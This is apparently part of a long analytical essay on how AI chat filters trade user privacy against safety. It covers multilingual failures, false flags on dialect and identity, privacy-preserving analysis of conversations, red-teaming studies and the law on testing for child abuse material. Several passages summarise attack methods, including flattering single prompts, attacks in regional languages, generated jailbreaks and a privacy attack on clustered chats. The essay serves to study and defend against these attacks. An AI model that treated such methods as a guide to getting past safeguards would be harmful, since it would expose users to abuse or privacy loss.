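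Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps the text of a flagged consumer chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It now also stores conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic says this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, none of its staff can read these conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when one is flagged. Anthropic logs every access, and the reviewers cannot change the log.

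An older statement, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, lets the company train its trust-and-safety models on flagged conversations even if the user has not agreed to training. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' policies, similarly reads Anthropic's privacy policy as letting users opt out of training on their conversations, except for flagged ones.

This process corrects false alarms more easily than missed harm. A reviewer may see a wrongly flagged conversation and fix its label, but nobody looks at a harmful conversation the filter missed unless someone reports it. So a filter that flags a dialect too often yields many innocent conversations in that dialect as training examples, while one that misses harm in Swahili yields few harmful Swahili chats.

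### Missed harm in less common languages

Earlier research found that chatbots refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English, especially in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern. The study tested 61 model configurations, counting the same model with different settings separately, on 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

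OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the other languages explained only about 2% of the responses checked, so it doesn't by itself account for Grok's results. The 61 configurations came from 16 models, so a few models account for most of the 22. Still, a developer can't assume that a rarer language is less safe without testing it.

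Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests became in another language. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms, such as theft and weapons. If the failures are this specific, speakers of the language could write test requests that target them, and the developer would not have to collect other speakers' chats.

Zhang and colleagues tested the chatbots' own refusals, while *UbuntuGuard* (2026) uses a test based on African languages to evaluate separate filters that check what goes in and out of a chatbot. Every family of models scored highest in English, where two filters scored above 97 out of 100. The paper warns that such scores do not carry over to languages with little training data, so a company that tested only in English would miss the problem.

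Developers can borrow training data from related languages instead of collecting conversations in every one. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into clusters, translates labelled safety examples into 13 widely used languages chosen from those clusters, and trains one filter intended for all 100. Speakers of the other 87 don't have to supply anything. But the translated examples cover what their original writers wrote about, not how people who speak Hausa or Quechua usually joke, complain or describe an illness. A filter needs examples of that ordinary speech to avoid flagging it by mistake.

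### False alarms about dialect and identity

Classifiers flagged innocent speech before chatbots became common. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2019 onwards in which hate speech classifiers reproduced the stereotypes of the people who labelled their training data. Other studies found that classifiers associated African American English and words for identities with toxicity.

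Stranisci and colleagues tested whether newer filters do the same. They took sentences from web pages that mentioned transgender or cisgender people and ran them through three filters that any developer can download.

| Filter | Flagged when mentioning cisgender people | Flagged when mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
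| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All these rates are high because the sentences had already set off at least one older filter of the kind developers use to clean training data. The rates therefore do not measure how often the filters would flag ordinary chats, and some of the sentences about transgender people may have been more explicit than the others. But two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the three filters flagged. That sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the true share of false alarms may be lower.

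Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a harder case. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine automated systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three such slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the community's judgements and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, none scored above 0.04.

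One filter, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its makers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. Most of the systems in the test date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The test also shows that rewriting the rules doesn't necessarily help. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, it became more lenient without getting better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

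More posts might not solve this either. The community members judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, but a filter usually doesn't know who the author is. The same sentence can be affectionate from one person and abusive from another. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this error is noise, and removing it requires a new input, the speaker's identity. A company could try to infer every user's race or sexual orientation from their past chats, but that would be far more intrusive than the original mistake. In a private conversation with a chatbot, a slur often has no target who could read it, so the company could stop treating the word alone as a violation.

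### A million chats

Even a filter that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because harmful chats are rare. Suppose 0.1% of 1 million chats are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of them, or 900. The false-positive rate is the share of the 999,000 harmless chats that the filter flags.

| False-positive rate | Innocent chats flagged | Harmful chats flagged | Share of flags that are right |
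|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 900 | About 4% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 900 | About 15% |

Reviewers have to read about 23 flagged chats to find a harmful one at the higher rate, and between six and seven at the lower rate.

Now suppose the rate is 0.5% for most users but 2% for people who write in a particular language. If an innocent person has 100 chats in a year and the errors are independent, the chance that the filter flags at least one of them is 39% for most users and 87% for people who write in that language. Under a policy like Anthropic's, the company could keep the flagged chat for two years. The performance gap therefore causes extra surveillance of this group even before anyone tries to fix it.

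The company could reduce false alarms by flagging only chats with higher scores, but the filter would catch fewer than 900 of the harmful ones. To keep catching 900 with fewer false alarms, it has to get better at distinguishing harmful chats from innocent ones that resemble them, which it can't learn from harmful examples alone. If every chat it has seen with a language's word for "kill" was a threat, it may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of danger. It also needs innocent chats that use the word, such as ones about killing weeds, killing time or killing a frozen computer program.

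Measuring the problem takes ordinary conversations too. To estimate a false-positive rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, the company needs roughly 3,000 innocent chats in the language. The flagged chats in its archive aren't enough, because the rate also depends on how many innocent chats the filter left alone. A random sample of 3,000 chats would contain only about three harmful ones, too few to estimate how often the filter misses harm. For that, the company needs another source, such as recruited testers.

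So premise 3 is partly true of false alarms, because correcting them takes examples of how the group ordinarily talks. But 3,000 chats is few compared with what a popular chatbot handles, and volunteers could supply many of them. People are least likely, though, to donate chats about their health, sexuality or legal troubles, which may be the ones the filter gets wrong.

### Children and people in crisis

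Some safety measures meant to protect users can require a company to make guesses about every user. For example, to give children a more restricted chatbot, the company has to work out which users are children.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so an adult's account may be moved from the ordinary version to the teenage one, which the adult can undo by verifying their age.

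Suppose 10% of 1 million users are under 18, and the model identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults as minors. It would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so two-thirds of its restrictions would be correct. That is much better than 4%, because minors are far more common among users than harmful chats are among conversations. But the 45,000 adults would have to accept the restrictions or provide more personal information. If the model often misjudged one group, such as adults with learning disabilities, its members would have to prove their age more often. Their proofs would also give the company the labels it needed to correct the model.

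Recognising a crisis is more intrusive because it means inferring someone's state of mind from what they write. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. The model's instructions gave potential self-harm as an example of a 4, which "likely needs review", and explicit threats of violence as an example of a 5. The scale therefore gives similar scores to people who may need a helpline and people who may need to be stopped from hurting others.

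Many people who write about suicide, such as bereaved relatives, nurses and novelists, are not in crisis. A false alarm that only makes the chatbot display a helpline number does them little harm. If the company alerted the police or a teenager's parents, the same mistake could do serious harm, for example by revealing to hostile parents that their child is gay. The more drastic the response, the more certain the company should be before acting, and the more it matters whether its model accurately detects distress across languages and cultures.

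### Studying chats without reading them

A company can learn a lot about how its filter treats people without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, originally called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and summarises it, leaving out names and other private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
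3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Analysts see the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10% of the original chats, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model made these judgements, though it had been 98% accurate on examples prepared to test it. Clio also sorted 19,476 conversations written by Claude in 15 languages into the right broad categories 94% of the time, with almost equal accuracy in every language. But conversations written by Claude are weak evidence about dialects, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can misread slang.

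Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They looked for clusters of conversations that the classifiers often flagged but that the model rated as harmless. They found people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' fighting statistics. They also found that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material that users asked to have translated. A company could use the same comparison to look for a language or dialect that its filter flags too often, without anyone reading the speakers' chats.

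The privacy protections are weaker for people Anthropic suspects. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. A stranger may therefore read an innocent person's conversation if it falls into a suspicious cluster.

Outsiders have also tested the research version. In 2026 Anthropic gave three research groups descriptions of clusters drawn from about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company passes clusters that reveal misuse to its safeguards team. The team receives only aggregated data, but even research use can lead to enforcement. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists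 at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports less reassuring results. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical chats and recovered a person's illness in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the person's age, sex and one symptom. The attack worked on fewer people when the system analysed more chats. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult on the real system to be worth attempting. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a good audit should assume a stronger attacker, especially now that more outsiders help to design the studies.

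Google's alternative, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Urania*, uses differential privacy at every stage, so its protection doesn't depend on a model correctly identifying private information. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has applied the method to requests to generate and edit images.

### What minimum sizes hide

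Minimum-size rules protect small groups from a real risk of exposure. Anthropic's list of privacy harms includes learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable religious congregation. But the same rules can prevent a company from noticing that it serves such a group badly.

Tamkin and colleagues don't give Clio's minimum cluster size. Suppose it is 50 conversations, and speakers of one language account for one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of their conversations. Even if all 25 were about the same problem, Clio would either drop the cluster or absorb it into a larger one. The company would need a sample of 500,000 to expect 50, and far more if the conversations covered many topics. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies, which will improve privacy but make small groups' problems harder to detect.

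Anthropic's published statistics have a similar limit. Its *Data Documentation* (2026) sets a minimum of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. In a sample of 1 million, a country with 0.01% of the conversations would have about 100, which is below the minimum.

Differential privacy has the same drawback for small groups. A company could instead take a larger sample of conversations in the rare language, but its model would then process a larger share of those speakers' chats than of anyone else's. For a very small community, asking a few dozen speakers to report wrongly blocked requests would probably be more informative and less intrusive.

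### Misusers and the people who resemble them

The original dilemma concerned people whom a system served badly through no fault of their own. But someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud has no claim to a filter that misses them, and only a weak objection to a reviewer reading the relevant chat. They are still entitled to some things, such as secure storage of their data and a penalty in proportion to what they did.

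Other people have a complaint when a filter misses harm. A fraudster who gets help writing messages in Swahili will mostly target Swahili speakers, so a filter that works only in English protects Swahili speakers less than English speakers. In that respect, premise 2 applies to the potential victims.

People who only resemble misusers have done nothing to weaken their claim to privacy. A security engineer may use the same words as a criminal, and a transgender teenager asking about puberty may set off a filter for sexual content. When some speakers of a language misuse a chatbot, their misuse doesn't justify keeping more of the other speakers' conversations.

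A company might answer that everyone accepts some inspection for safety, as passengers do at an airport. This is a fair defence of scanning all chats automatically if the harm is serious enough, but a much weaker defence of unequal error rates. If airport scanners stopped passengers from one country four times as often because nobody had adjusted them, those passengers could reasonably demand that the airport fix the scanners.

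Premise 4 is also stronger here than it was for datasets of unnamed faces. A flagged chat can remain linked to an account, and the company may use it both to decide whether to ban the account's owner and to train the filter.

The company can separate reviewing a flagged chat from training on it. Once a reviewer has cleared a chat, the company could remove the flag from the user's record and delete the text unless the user agrees to donate it for training. The donated chats would include some innocent examples that are hard to classify and that volunteers might not think to provide. The company would still need reviewers who understand the language, and in a community of a few thousand speakers, the reviewer may know the person who wrote the chat.

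## Can red-teaming and generated attacks replace records of real misuse?

A company that wants to read fewer of its users' chats can look for its filter's failures by paying people to attack the chatbot (red-teaming) or by having a model write the attacks. Either would weaken premise 4 of the dilemma, because the company would learn from these attacks instead of surveilling the people its filter fails.

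### Who notices which harms?

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in *STAR* (2024) whether it matters who attacks a chatbot and who judges the result. They had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each to make it break a particular rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. The researchers assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders. Two other people, usually members of the targeted group, then judged each conversation. If they strongly disagreed, a third person weighed their reasons.

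Members of the targeted group found that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the conversations they judged, compared with 41% for outsiders. Members objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge something hateful the user had written. For the rule on stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (44% and 41%).

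Group members were no better than outsiders at attacking the chatbot. They got it to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could be due to chance. So a company could have outsiders write the abuse and ask group members only to judge the results. Attacking and judging took about the same number of hours, so this would spare the group a good deal of work.

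But paid attackers are a poor guide to what goes wrong in ordinary use. Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of the attackers' conversations with real conversations that users had flagged for the chatbot's bad behavior.

| Topic | STAR's attacks | Chats flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice about gender or race | 42% | 4% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 30% |
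| Software and image analysis | 0% | 13% |

Much of the difference comes from STAR's instructions, which directed attackers to look for prejudice. But two earlier collections of attacks, which gave people more freedom, didn't fully match the real complaints either. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users encounter it.

### Testing in other languages

All of STAR's testers lived in the United States and wrote in English. In November 2024, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in a language of their own country. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses the experts flagged, and 69.4% of the accepted ones were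 in regional languages.

IMDA warns that this partly reflects which languages the testers knew best. The figure is also a share of the successes, not a success rate, so it would rise if testers made more attempts in their own language. The experts' choice of what to test is at least as informative. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, both outside the test's common categories of bias. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well. This fits STAR's finding that people outside a group more often overlook positive stereotypes about it.

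IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a successor in which over 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether applications leaked data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English. That isn't true of every model and harm, since Zhang and colleagues found that Grok was least safe in English.

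In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write and judge 7,419 harmful prompts. The writers labelled 34% of the prompts "local", meaning a reader needs to know the culture or its history to fully understand the harm. One Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao should not be educated. An outsider might not know that the Badjao are an Indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, but these figures cover only prompts the writers thought of and don't show what real misusers ask.

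### The burden on the testers

These projects replace surveillance of many users with paid work by a few people, but the work can be unpleasant. A Black woman testing for hate speech may have to spend a morning trying to get a chatbot to insult Black women, or reading the insults and rating how bad they are.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teaming puts a distinctive strain on people because it is interactive. Red-teamers repeatedly play malicious people, anticipate the harm such people could do, and then document it. The paper treats red-teamers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety and concludes that their employers owe them more support. It draws partly on problems that AI content workers have reported. These reports are good evidence that the risk is real, but they don't establish how common the harm is.

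A company can't assume its testers are unusually resilient. In STAR's voluntary questionnaire, about a third of participants reported anxiety and 16% reported depression. DeepMind paid testers by the hour, at or above the local living wage, so they had no reason to rush. It also built in rest and let people opt out. These protections make the work safer, but testers still have to try to draw harmful output from the model.

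Matching testers to the targeted group also gives the most work to the people who are hardest to recruit. Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many Asian men, Hispanic men or nonbinary people as they had planned. About 7% of STAR's participants were Asian and 55% were white. If a company tested equal numbers of attacks on both groups and let only members of each group judge the attacks on it, each Asian participant would have to judge between seven and eight times as many attacks as each white participant. Members of a small group are more likely to end up in a balanced dataset for the same reason.

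Even so, the dilemma is much weaker here. Testers can know what they are agreeing to, get paid and stop when they want, and the company holds group labels for a few hundred people instead of all its users. STAR took 3,236 hours of testers' time, which would cost about $81,000 at an assumed $25 an hour, or less than $10 per conversation. A large developer could easily afford to double everyone's breaks and add counselling.

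Singapore's challenge suggests a way to make red-teaming less unpleasant. IMDA asked participants to write as ordinary users with no bad intentions, and 86.1% of the accepted failures took only one prompt. Testers can find failures like these without spending hours pretending to be bigots.

### Attacks written by models

Aakanksha and colleagues needed more examples than their writers had supplied. For each language, they took 100 of the human prompts, half of them about local harms, and had a model rephrase them and write alternatives. They then trained a chatbot on a mixture in which 15% of the examples concerned safety. In tests in six languages, the share of harmful answers fell by about 55% overall and by at least 37% in every language. Training only on local examples cut harms that people recognise everywhere by 78%, about 12 points more than training only on examples of those harms.

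A hundred prompts per language from paid speakers therefore helped considerably, and required no user conversations. But the main test used English prompts translated into the other languages, and the test of local harms used the same collection that the hundred prompts came from. Neither test is strong evidence of how a model would handle requests written by real users.

The writers typed the Hindi prompts in Roman letters, as many people do online, and the researchers converted them into Hindi's own script. A chatbot that learns only from the converted text may do worse on messages typed in Roman letters. GovInsider quotes a warning that safeguards can "quietly fail when users switch languages, scripts or resort to regional language slang". Generated data can preserve such habits only if the human examples contain them and nobody edits them out.

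For some kinds of misuse, a company needs hardly any real examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote plain-language rules, mainly about chemical weapons, for what its filters should block and allow, and had models generate examples of both. The filters cut the success rate of a set of generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. People also spent thousands of hours attacking an early version, because a test made of generated attacks can leave out kinds of attack that the generator didn't produce.

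The dilemma disappears for the harmful half of this training data, because experts can write down what a chatbot must not explain about chemical weapons and no group of users has to supply the examples. The harmless half is more difficult. *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends checking that supposedly harmless examples aren't too close to the boundary with harmful ones, because their labels would be unreliable. That is sensible for weapons, but for a dialect or a reclaimed slur, the cases near the boundary are the ones that filters already get wrong. The small average rise in refusals could also hide a much larger rise for such speech.

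### When the examples are pictures of victims

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case because the real examples are records of crimes against the children in them. A filter that misses this material leaves the victims unprotected, but training the filter on more examples means copying and reusing those records. The children could not consent to that use, although some survivors might be able to as adults.

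Offenders already use victims' images as training data. A British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. It also describes making new abuse images from existing ones as a further victimisation of the children pictured. Although a safety filter has the opposite purpose and produces no pictures, whoever trains one on real images has to hold them, and a leak would harm the victims.

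Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images raises a separate legal problem. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess such images even if a computer generated them, so a developer who runs the test risks committing the offence. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute, reports that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, asks testers to imitate real misuse while staying within the law, but for images these aims conflict.

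The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers authorise testers and give them a legal defence. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until ministers make regulations under it. According to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. AISI expects the conditions for testing to include measures to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

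The IWF (2025) welcomed the plan. The children's charity NSPCC also welcomed it but wanted the tests to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Their support for testing doesn't imply support for training on victims' images. The act defines testing as checking whether a technology can create prohibited material or was made or adapted to do so. The definition doesn't mention training a filter.

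American testers have less protection. The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, says they work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its law, but testers there still face stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour protecting companies from prosecution for such tests, and OpenAI asks for one in state law in its *Child Protection Blueprint*. A broad exemption would give anyone caught with such images an excuse, which is a good reason to authorise named organisations, as the British act does.

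Developers may also face prosecution for what their users create. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) finds that this risk can depend on a model's intended purpose and the provider's moderation policies. A developer could therefore be liable partly because of weak safeguards it could not lawfully test.

### Alternatives to training on victims' images

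Finding images that police already know about doesn't require training a model. The factsheet describes a scan that takes about 15 seconds to check a traveller's phone for files in a national police database. The border officer receives an alert and does not see the image. The scan adds little to the victims' exposure, because the police hold the database anyway, but it can't detect new images.

Demand for tools that can detect previously unseen abuse material is likely to grow. In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom completed rules that require large platforms to look for such material in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The child safety organisation Thorn warns in *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* that ordinary filters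 for adult content, which a company might hope to adapt, may miss signals specific to abuse material.

Developers can also try to make a generator unable to produce such images. Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024) explains that removing abuse images from the training data is not enough, because some models can combine what they learned from adult content and from innocent pictures of children. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* therefore calls for keeping adult content and pictures of children apart in training data. A developer whose model produces adult content could leave out pictures of children. The model would then draw children badly, but this performance gap would protect them, so premise 2 would be false.

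A developer faces the full dilemma if its classifier for new abuse images works worse for one group of victims. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of the images of light-skinned children but only 75% of those of dark-skinned children. Out of 1,000 images of each group, it misses 100 of light-skinned children and 250 of dark-skinned children. If a better model doesn't close the gap, the developer needs more records of dark-skinned victims. It can't recruit volunteers, and generating artificial examples would be a crime in the UK.

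The least harmful option may be for the police or another authorised body to train the classifier where the images are already stored and release only the classifier, so companies would not receive copies of the images. But the classifier might retain traces of particular images, and staff might have to look at more of them to check the labels.

Survivors should have a say in whether this is acceptable. One may want every copy destroyed, while another may want the images used if that would help police find other children. Letting each survivor withdraw their own images from training would respect both wishes. If many survivors from a group with few images in the training data withdrew, the classifier might miss more images of children like them, and the authorised body would have to accept this rather than press them to change their minds.
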